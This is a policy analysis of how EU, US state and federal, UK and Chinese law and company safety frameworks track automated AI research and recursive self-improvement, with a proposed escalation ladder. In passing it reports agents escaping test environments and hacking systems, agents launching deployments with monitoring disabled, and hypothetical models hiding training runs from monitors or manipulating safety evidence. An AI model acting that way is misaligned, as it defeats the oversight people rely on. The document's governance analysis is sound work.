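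The first known inquiries concern incidents, disclosed by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

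Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The investigations could produce the first official answer on how far the exemption extends. A security test looks more like scientific research than routine product development does, so if the Commission can regulate agents in a test, it would have an even stronger case for regulating agents that routinely work on commercial models. If the Commission loses on testing, whether it can regulate those agents would remain an open question.

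### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

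The law is about catastrophic risk. The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
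- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition does not include automated research. A company that doubled its pace of research would have a catastrophic risk to assess only if the speedup made one of these outcomes more likely.

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines "extensively", so a company could use a model for part of its research for some time before deciding that its use was extensive.

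The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Office does not receive the underlying evidence, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention these summaries.

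Some incidents must be reported to the Office even if nobody was hurt. One example is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's list is narrower because it requires serious harm, disruption or a breach of rights. The deception category might still not have covered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, because impersonating a website's administrator is not necessarily deceiving the developer.

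SB 53's whistleblower provisions apply to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. These provisions might not cover an engineer on the training team, but California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer for reporting a breach. Neither law clearly protects an employee who thinks lawful research is moving too fast.

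The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a single fine is unlikely to deter a large company, though publicity or fines for repeated violations might.

The most useful provision for automated research may be California's penalty for companies that break their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework that people will approve every large training run, breaking that promise is illegal. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

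SB 53 is also stricter about redactions than most voluntary arrangements. A company may remove trade secrets and security information from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the changes as bringing the act closer to California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

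Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that California's law and New York's RAISE Act use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks. The New York law therefore does not name automated research either. Kwon and Casper found that it also requires quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments and leaves "extensively" undefined.

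New York differs most in how it supervises companies. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so the office will know which companies to question. The office can also write rules, which might let it specify what the summaries must contain. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days from discovery. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

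New York's law is narrower than California's in two ways. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in it to California's whistleblower protections. The law also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover an internal model used only in San Francisco.

### Federal powers and pre-emption

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*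 reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony.

Consumer protection law applies to internal research only indirectly. If a company told customers that experts reviewed every change to its models when they did not, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A company that made no such claim would be much harder to pursue, since the FTC would probably have to show that the company's research practices caused or were likely to cause substantial harm to consumers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order.

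The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would give officials more direct access by requiring developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model used only internally. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could ignore the disclosure requirement and run a powerful internal model for years without the government finding out.

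Federal action could also weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) places New York's law within a wider debate over whether the federal government should override state AI rules. In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though such an order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

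California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also accept compliance with suitable federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own, a provision the law firm Davis Polk notes for New York. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues still described the two states' transparency documents as legal requirements.

### The UK and China

The UK has no statute that requires developers to report on their internal use of AI for research. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

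China has binding AI rules, but they concern services and content. The Future of Life Institute lists 2023 measures that require generative AI providers to act promptly when they detect illegal content or misuse, and then to inform the authorities. The measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not normally cover a Chinese developer's unreleased research model.

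### One training run under each law

Suppose on 11 January 2027 an unreleased model at a large US developer designs its successor's training and launches the run. Staff set a general goal and a compute budget, but nobody reviews the design. The run lasts three months, nothing goes wrong, and the company releases the successor in July. The company has signed the EU's Code, sells its models in Europe, and uses the unreleased model in its Paris and New York offices.

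| Who | What they would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, on Pistillo's reading | That the company uses the unreleased model to develop others, in general terms | When the company puts the model into service, or when it updates the Model Report |
| European Commission, on the narrower reading | That a large new model is coming, but not who designed its training | By about 25 January |
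| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | By about 11 April, on a quarterly schedule |
| New York's new office | The same kind of summary | By about 11 April |
| FTC | Nothing, unless it demands relevant documents | No fixed date |
| UK and Chinese governments | Nothing | No date |
| The public | The successor's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments | July |

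The state summaries could arrive as the training run finished. They might not mention the run, because the company has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk rather than describe how it does research. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule in California and the Office had not objected, the California summary could arrive around when the successor was released.

The company's own staff would know first, and they could report the launch as a breach of California law if the company's framework had promised human approval of large training runs. Without that promise, launching the run this way would probably be legal in both states.

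If the unreleased model in the example had hidden the launch from the company's monitors, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to tell California within 15 days of discovering it and New York within 72 hours of determining that the event was reportable. In the EU, the same event might not count as a serious incident, because it had caused no harm.

### Whether reporting rules miss automated research

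In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that current mandatory reporting either does not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or does not specify which indicators they must report. The paper comes partly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and its authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

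California's and New York's laws cover internal use but don't specify any indicators of automation. The EU's Code comes closest to doing so, because it names the ability to automate AI research and requires a description of how companies use models to build other models. But it doesn't set a measure of how much research AI does or how fast that research moves, and it may not apply to a model that stays inside the company. None of these laws requires any of the nine measures in Example AI's fictional quarterly report.

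Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report, among other things, the share of research contributions that AI produces and how they divide research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers. A regulator would need the spending figures to estimate whether automated research could keep accelerating, and could not work them out from a summary of catastrophic risk. New York's new office may be able to add some indicators through its rules. The California Government Operations Agency's recommendation on automation levels would address part of the gap if adopted.

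## Company thresholds for AI-driven acceleration

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer decides what goes into it. The most detailed thresholds for automated research are therefore those companies set for themselves.

### How a threshold works

A working threshold needs a definition of the capability or speedup, a way to measure it, a person or body that decides whether the company has reached it, and a response the company commits to in advance. Companies commit early because a burdensome precaution is easier to accept before a valuable model is at stake.

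Suppose a company promises to stop agents from launching training runs without approval once AI doubles its pace of research. Its analysts estimate a speedup of 1.8 times, with a range from 1.4 to 2.4. The company can carry on as before if it goes by the central estimate, but it should already have imposed the restriction if it must act as soon as the range includes 2. Unless the company chose between these rules beforehand, the decision falls to someone who probably also has to answer for any setbacks the restriction causes.

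### Three companies' definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Both of these frameworks predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
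|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Critical: an AI agent surpasses human research scientists, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
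| Measurement | Evidence and argument, with no fixed list of tests | Tests of research and coding, with expert judgement | Regular early warning tests |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Response | Security projects, logging of critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

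A company that doubled its pace of research could meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no number, so its managers could reasonably decide that a doubling did or didn't reach it.

OpenAI made the strongest promise, a halt, but set the highest speedup threshold for it. By the time a fivefold pace had lasted three months, the company would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The other criterion for the Critical level, an agent better than human research scientists, could give an earlier warning if OpenAI's tests could recognise such an agent.

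OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy, and the later version made it a separate category. Google DeepMind's definition became vaguer. In May 2024 it gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its lower level, but it later replaced that figure with the word "substantially".

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

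Anthropic has revised its policy most often. The first version, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint for further testing and added one for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the new threshold into a lower one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress.

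Anthropic's current policy has no separate level for entry-level research. The company writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses, but it has not added any.

Anthropic also changed what it promised to do when a model passed a threshold. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy such a model only if it had the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

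Under Anthropic's July 2026 revision, acceleration from AI does not count if it only offsets a slowdown. For example, if good ideas are running out and a company's progress would have fallen by half without AI, then AI that keeps progress at the old pace has doubled it compared with what it would have been. Anthropic excluded this case because the pace might stay level, and the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision took effect a week before the date on which Anthropic's next risk report would assess its models.

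### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic can meet the threshold without any model that could replace its researchers. It calls this route "dramatic acceleration", and three things must be true:

- The company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest it has achieved without them over at least three model generations.
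- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company's compute triples in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold, because the ninefold gain would happen twice. At 1.9 times the rate, it would grow about 65-fold. A company just below the threshold is therefore hard to distinguish from one that has crossed it, although both are progressing much faster than before.

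### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic published its risk report in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly.

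Anthropic concluded that it had not yet doubled its earlier pace, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. The company's clearest tests had stopped registering improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its measurements were therefore becoming less useful as the decision became close.

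As Zinner describes the report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR read the private version, in which one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that "they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

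A company can cross the threshold while the risk from its current models is still low. It may be improving its models twice as fast as before, but the current ones may be too weak, or too closely watched, to cause a catastrophe. The threshold is useful because it should give people time to prepare for later models.

Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on METR's public conclusions about the pace of progress and AI's share in it. Cotra added that the speedup could compound, since better models would make researchers faster still, and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. This forecast is very uncertain, but it bears on Anthropic's third condition, which would not be met if the pace levelled off at twice the old one.

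The disagreement was partly about dates, since METR's review of the risk report concerned mid-July and Cotra was judging the evidence available in October. An acceleration just below a factor of two in July could have exceeded two by the autumn. Anthropic disclosed its own determination in its November share-offering filing, but it based that determination on expected models as well as its overall pace, so the filing does not establish whether the company had crossed the threshold in July.

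### Why the same evidence gives different verdicts

Whether the recent pace meets the threshold depends first on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace, about 29 index points a year, with an earlier average of about 15. But Anthropic's policy requires comparing it with the fastest extended period without significant help from AI, which is at least as fast as the average. If the company had gained 20 points a year over three earlier model generations, the recent pace would be only 1.45 times the baseline.

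Anthropic's account of 2025 makes the baseline harder to choose. The first part of the speedup belongs in the baseline if better ideas or more staff caused it and it lasted for three generations before AI contributed much, but not if AI was already contributing significantly. Someone has to decide when AI's help became significant, and the company's staff disagree about how much it has contributed.

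The index matters as much, because METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions. New models can also change the result quickly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated in a system card that the speedup was at least 1.5, about six weeks before METR's main estimate of 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

A total speedup of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 times the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, as METR guessed, it contributed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On this calculation, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one.

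Anthropic's definition requires the total pace to double and AI to account for a substantial part of that, but AI need not double the pace alone. A company with a total speedup of 2.1 could meet the threshold even if AI's contribution were 1.88. Anthropic's statement in August that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2" described AI's contribution, so it could be true of a company that had crossed the threshold.

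Taken literally, the comparison with progress without AI is more demanding. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x speedup, the other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old one. Anthropic would then be moving 1.61 times as fast as it would without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The table applies the same arithmetic to other assumptions.

| Assumption | Total speedup | AI's share of the excess | Speedup from AI alone | Actual pace ÷ pace without AI |
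|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| The same, with less credit to AI | 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| The indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| Index that includes all developers' models | 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| Baseline of 20 points a year | 1.45 | 80% | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Top of METR's confidence interval | 2.8 | 80% | 2.44 | 2.06 |

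Only the last row meets every test. With AI's share at 80%, the total speedup would have to reach about 2.67 for Anthropic to move twice as fast as it would without AI. On this reading, Cotra's conclusion was premature, and so was Anthropic's unless the company expected much more acceleration.

A looser reading, in which the "expected" rate is simply the old trend projected forward, is also reasonable. If Anthropic already had to show that its pace was double what it would be without AI, it would have little need for a separate condition about AI's share. But the July revision supports the stricter reading, since the problem it addressed arose from comparing actual progress with progress in a world without advanced AI. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by publishing its calculation and the two baseline rates it uses. Without them, two careful assessors could agree on every measurement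 and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

### What follows once the threshold is met

Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stopping. The company plans four kinds of work:

- ambitious and possibly unconventional research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical development activity, which AI would search for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution
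- systematic assessments of Claude's alignment, including by examining the model's internal workings
- internal tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside participants in its bug bounty programmes

Anthropic would also publish its progress, subject to review by at least one independent expert organisation. Many of these measures would help against a misaligned agent that tried to tamper with its successor, but none directly limits how fast research may go or which decisions agents may make. Anthropic draws part of this plan from its safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

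Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by leading states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also prevent its own employees, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules on internal use. Because AI systems might by then produce much of the safety evidence, the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

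Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument for safety or had lost its lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that theirs are safe. Anthropic would then wait until its own protections were at least as good. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

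As worded, both commitments concern a particular model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's November determination was about its expected rate of progress. A day earlier, it had assessed its newest released model as below the threshold. The company may therefore have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers either commitment.

The same gap affects outside review. Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted risk report if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important evidence. This rule may not apply if no single model has crossed the threshold, although the general plan for outside review still applies. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and promised further reports.

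### Who can waive the response

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if the case for proceeding depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks. The board can change the responsible scaling policy after consulting the trust.

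Anthropic's staff have some ability to object. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, and anyone on the staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

It is unclear whether the policy can be legally enforced. Anthropic calls it voluntary and uses separate documents where legal requirements, such as California's, differ from it. Breaking a promise in the policy would therefore not necessarily break California law.

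OpenAI's leaders can overrule their internal safety advisers, but the board's safety committee can reverse that decision. The April 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in an earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have left themselves some room to respond to competition.

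### The case for and against self-set thresholds

Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to study the most capable models. This is a serious argument, but every company can make it at once. Three developers could each be willing to pause if the others did, yet all continue because none has enough evidence about the other two.

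A company that judges itself may also be lenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that the August report conceded versions of several objections without changing its conclusions. A company can also move a threshold that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic may have done in another part of its policy. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new definition.

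Anthropic said it revised the threshold to match more closely the danger it was meant to detect, and the earlier wording may have been a poor fit. But when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is correcting the definition or avoiding the old threshold. A company could reduce this suspicion by applying both definitions to its current models for a year and publishing both results.

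The trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report since April 2026, but it had not requested one by August, including for the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research, but not at the trust's request. Mowshowitz thought the trust should at least request a review next time.

Thresholds that companies set for themselves have produced information that current law does not require. Anthropic had to define a doubling, state whether it had reached one and give reasons, which gave METR a specific claim to test. Flexibility is also useful while nobody knows which measurements will still work in a year. But Anthropic does not regard company policies as the best long-term arrangement. It writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

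## Government early warning and escalation

Before a government can take over any of that judgement, it has to find out in time that a company's research has changed. A warning system needs five parts: a signal, a channel that carries it to the government, an analyst able to judge it, an official with authority to act, and a response prepared in advance. If any part fails, a warning may not lead to action.

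### Where the chain breaks today

| Link | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Companies' voluntary figures, outside assessments, incident reports to states | Companies' voluntary figures, the AI Security Institute's tests |
| Channel | State offices, voluntary agreements with CAISSI | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Analyst | CAISSI | AI Security Institute |
| Authority | No official with specific powers over AI research | Ministers, under general emergency law |
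| Ready response | Exercises, but no agreed plan for a sudden acceleration | A new Cabinet committee that could prepare one |

In the US, warning signs often don't reach government analysts. California receives summaries of companies' risk assessments, but no federal law requires companies to tell CAISI how they do their research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, mentions a federal programme that gives 30 days' early access to new models. The programme helps defenders patch software before attackers gain the same capabilities, but a company may have used a model for research for months before early access begins.

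The UK has capable analysts but little authority over the companies that matter most. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee could help ministers agree on a response quickly, but it gives them no new powers over companies. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, but faster research alone would hardly qualify. British regulations could also apply only to activity in the UK, such as work at Google DeepMind's London offices, and not to a training run in Texas.

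Preparation has mostly consisted of exercises. RAND, a US research organisation, simulates meetings at which the National Security Council's most senior members decide how to respond to advanced AI. After one set of exercises, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, stronger biological surveillance and playbooks for using both. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urged governments to help protect model weights and algorithms.

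In October 2026, RAND published a perspective titled *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Gopal Sarma, Rachel Steratore and two colleagues. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it identifies an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight the agent needs. Steratore argued in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare.

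### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress published its plan in August 2026, in response to the open statement that employees of frontier developers had signed in July. It found good evidence that automation was advancing, but much weaker evidence about how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It therefore proposed five criteria for near-term policy. A measure should:

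- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks of automated research prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

The Institute's 23 measures fall into seven areas:

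| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 1. Companies voluntarily publish information on automation. 2. Congress requires disclosure of risk management, incidents and the principles that guide models' behaviour, and protects whistleblowers. |
| State capacity | 3. Congress funds and empowers CAISSI. 4. The White House gives each agency a clear role. 5. Intelligence agencies track foreign AI development and protect US companies. |
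| Risk management | 6. CAISSI writes guidelines for a rapid rise in capabilities. |
| Verification technology | 7. CAISSI and industry form a consortium. 8. The consortium sets up hardware for testing. 9. It runs prize competitions. 10. It coordinates a fully verifiable data centre. 11. Two federal science agencies fund research. 12. Intelligence agencies monitor foreign computing power. |
| Resilience | 13. Agencies strengthen cybersecurity. 14. Congress and health agencies strengthen biosecurity. |
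| The US lead | 15. Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. 16. Tighter controls on AI chips. 17. Action against rivals who train models on US models' outputs. 18. Tracking of chip sales. 19. Security guidelines for model weights. 20. More electricity. 21. Easier construction of data centres. |
| International cooperation | 22. The US and China discuss guidelines and verification. 23. National AI institutes work together on both. |

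The measures on state capacity matter most for early warning. The Institute wants CAISSI, which it calls CAISI, to have at least $84 million a year, and had earlier recommended a staff of 184. Anthropic earned that much about every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2026, but $84 million would still pay for a lot of measurement. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work, so repeating it at four companies every quarter would take eight or nine people working full time.

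Access to senior officials and AI developers is harder to obtain than staff. The Institute for Progress proposes giving CAISSI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and placing its staff inside frontier developers. CAISSI would also coordinate outside evaluators and pay developers for security and alignment work, for example by subsidising compute. Those payments could create a conflict of interest if the same officials had to report that the work they had funded was failing.

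The Institute proposes making the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISSI, the government's lead on frontier AI. CAISSI would supply evaluations to the agencies that handle biological, cyber and financial risks. Congress has not decided how to divide these responsibilities, and the two pending bills on emergency powers name different departments. If both passed, a company could receive conflicting orders during the same incident.

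A system that monitored only US companies would miss an acceleration of AI development in China. The Institute therefore wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to run a joint organisation that collects intelligence on Chinese developers, regulators and chip companies. Its analysts would share raw intelligence, hire private AI specialists and warn senior officials when Chinese development posed an imminent risk. The analysts may find it easier to count a developer's chips than to learn how much of its research is led by AI.

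The guidelines in measure 6 would set thresholds in advance. Once a company crossed one, the government would consider encouraging it to move people and compute away from the riskiest research and towards safety, resilience or serving customers. The Institute argues that without a plan, a frightened public could push politicians into cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres. It does not argue that automation already justifies encouraging companies to redirect their resources.

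The plan's weakest point is that it does not ensure companies would disclose the warning signs. The Institute argues that the public interest in companies' automation figures outweighs commercial secrecy, but it does not recommend requiring companies to publish them, so a company whose research was accelerating could stay silent. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would fill part of the gap by requiring reports on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the bill refers to a model that has shown this ability "when unprompted", so it may not cover research agents, which normally work on instructions.

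Seven of the measures are meant to extend the US lead over China, including two that would add electric power and data centres. The Institute reasons that a larger lead would let US companies shift compute to safety without falling behind. But the same compute could also speed up automated research, and the plan does not require companies to use their extra time for safety.

### Four possible triggers

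A government also has to decide which signals should make it act. Each of the main candidates would sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real danger.

| Trigger | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|
| A measured speedup | One unusually large training run, or a baseline from a slow period | Faster progress on open-ended work that benchmarks do not test |
| A line of research run wholly by AI | Agents that tune code on a small budget | A line in which a person approves everything without reading it |
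| A surge of unreviewed flags | A new, more sensitive monitor | Agents that avoid or disable the monitors |
| A serious incident | An accident unrelated to automated research | Research that accelerates for months without an accident |

METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speedup, 1.5 to 2.8, roughly shows the random error in such measurements. If a government acted whenever the estimate reached 2, errors of that size would lead it to act on a company whose true speedup was 1.6 about one time in twelve, and to miss a company at 2.5 just as often. The government could avoid most false alarms by waiting until the whole interval was above 2, but it would then miss the faster company about seven times in ten. The choice of index also adds error. In August, the Institute for Progress noted that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new, steeper trend while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup.

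A line of research run wholly by AI is closer to a loss of human control, but officials would need to define it precisely. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reported that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. People still directed the experiments, so a loosely worded trigger for escalation would have raised a false alarm. Jackson's article for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to separate routine development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. One practical test would be whether the agents can also start large training runs or alter the tests used on a successor.

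A government can count monitoring flags quickly, but the count is easy to misread. If Anthropic's monitors became more sensitive and flagged two transcripts in every thousand instead of one, the count would double even if the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. The count could also fall as the danger grew, if agents did more of their work without monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A government that used the number of flags as a trigger would therefore also need to know how much work went unmonitored.

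Incidents provide the clearest evidence, but only after something has gone wrong and only if someone reports it. In the German wiki case that Moody describes, reporting apparently took many months.

### An illustrative ladder

No trigger is reliable on its own, so a government could take mild steps on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for severe ones. The ladder below illustrates this with invented numbers, and no government has adopted it.

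| Step | What sets it off | What the government does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer reporting | An estimated speedup of 1.5, or a doubling of the time from flag to fix | Requires monthly instead of quarterly reports | After six months below both levels |
| 2. Inspection | An estimated speedup of 2, an AI-run line of research with access to a successor's training, or a serious incident that the company has contained | Sends CAISSI staff to examine records within ten days | When the company has corrected the problems they find |
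| 3. Limit on one line of research | Inspectors find that people cannot review or stop the work | Pauses that work and lets the company use the compute elsewhere | When reviewers catch enough planted flaws |
| 4. Emergency order | A serious incident that is still going on or likely to recur soon | Orders the company to suspend a model | After 72 hours, unless a court extends it |

The third step follows a suggestion by Chan, Winter and colleagues that governments, data centre operators and AI companies develop ways to pause specific research workloads. Like most steps on the ladder, this one would need new legal powers.

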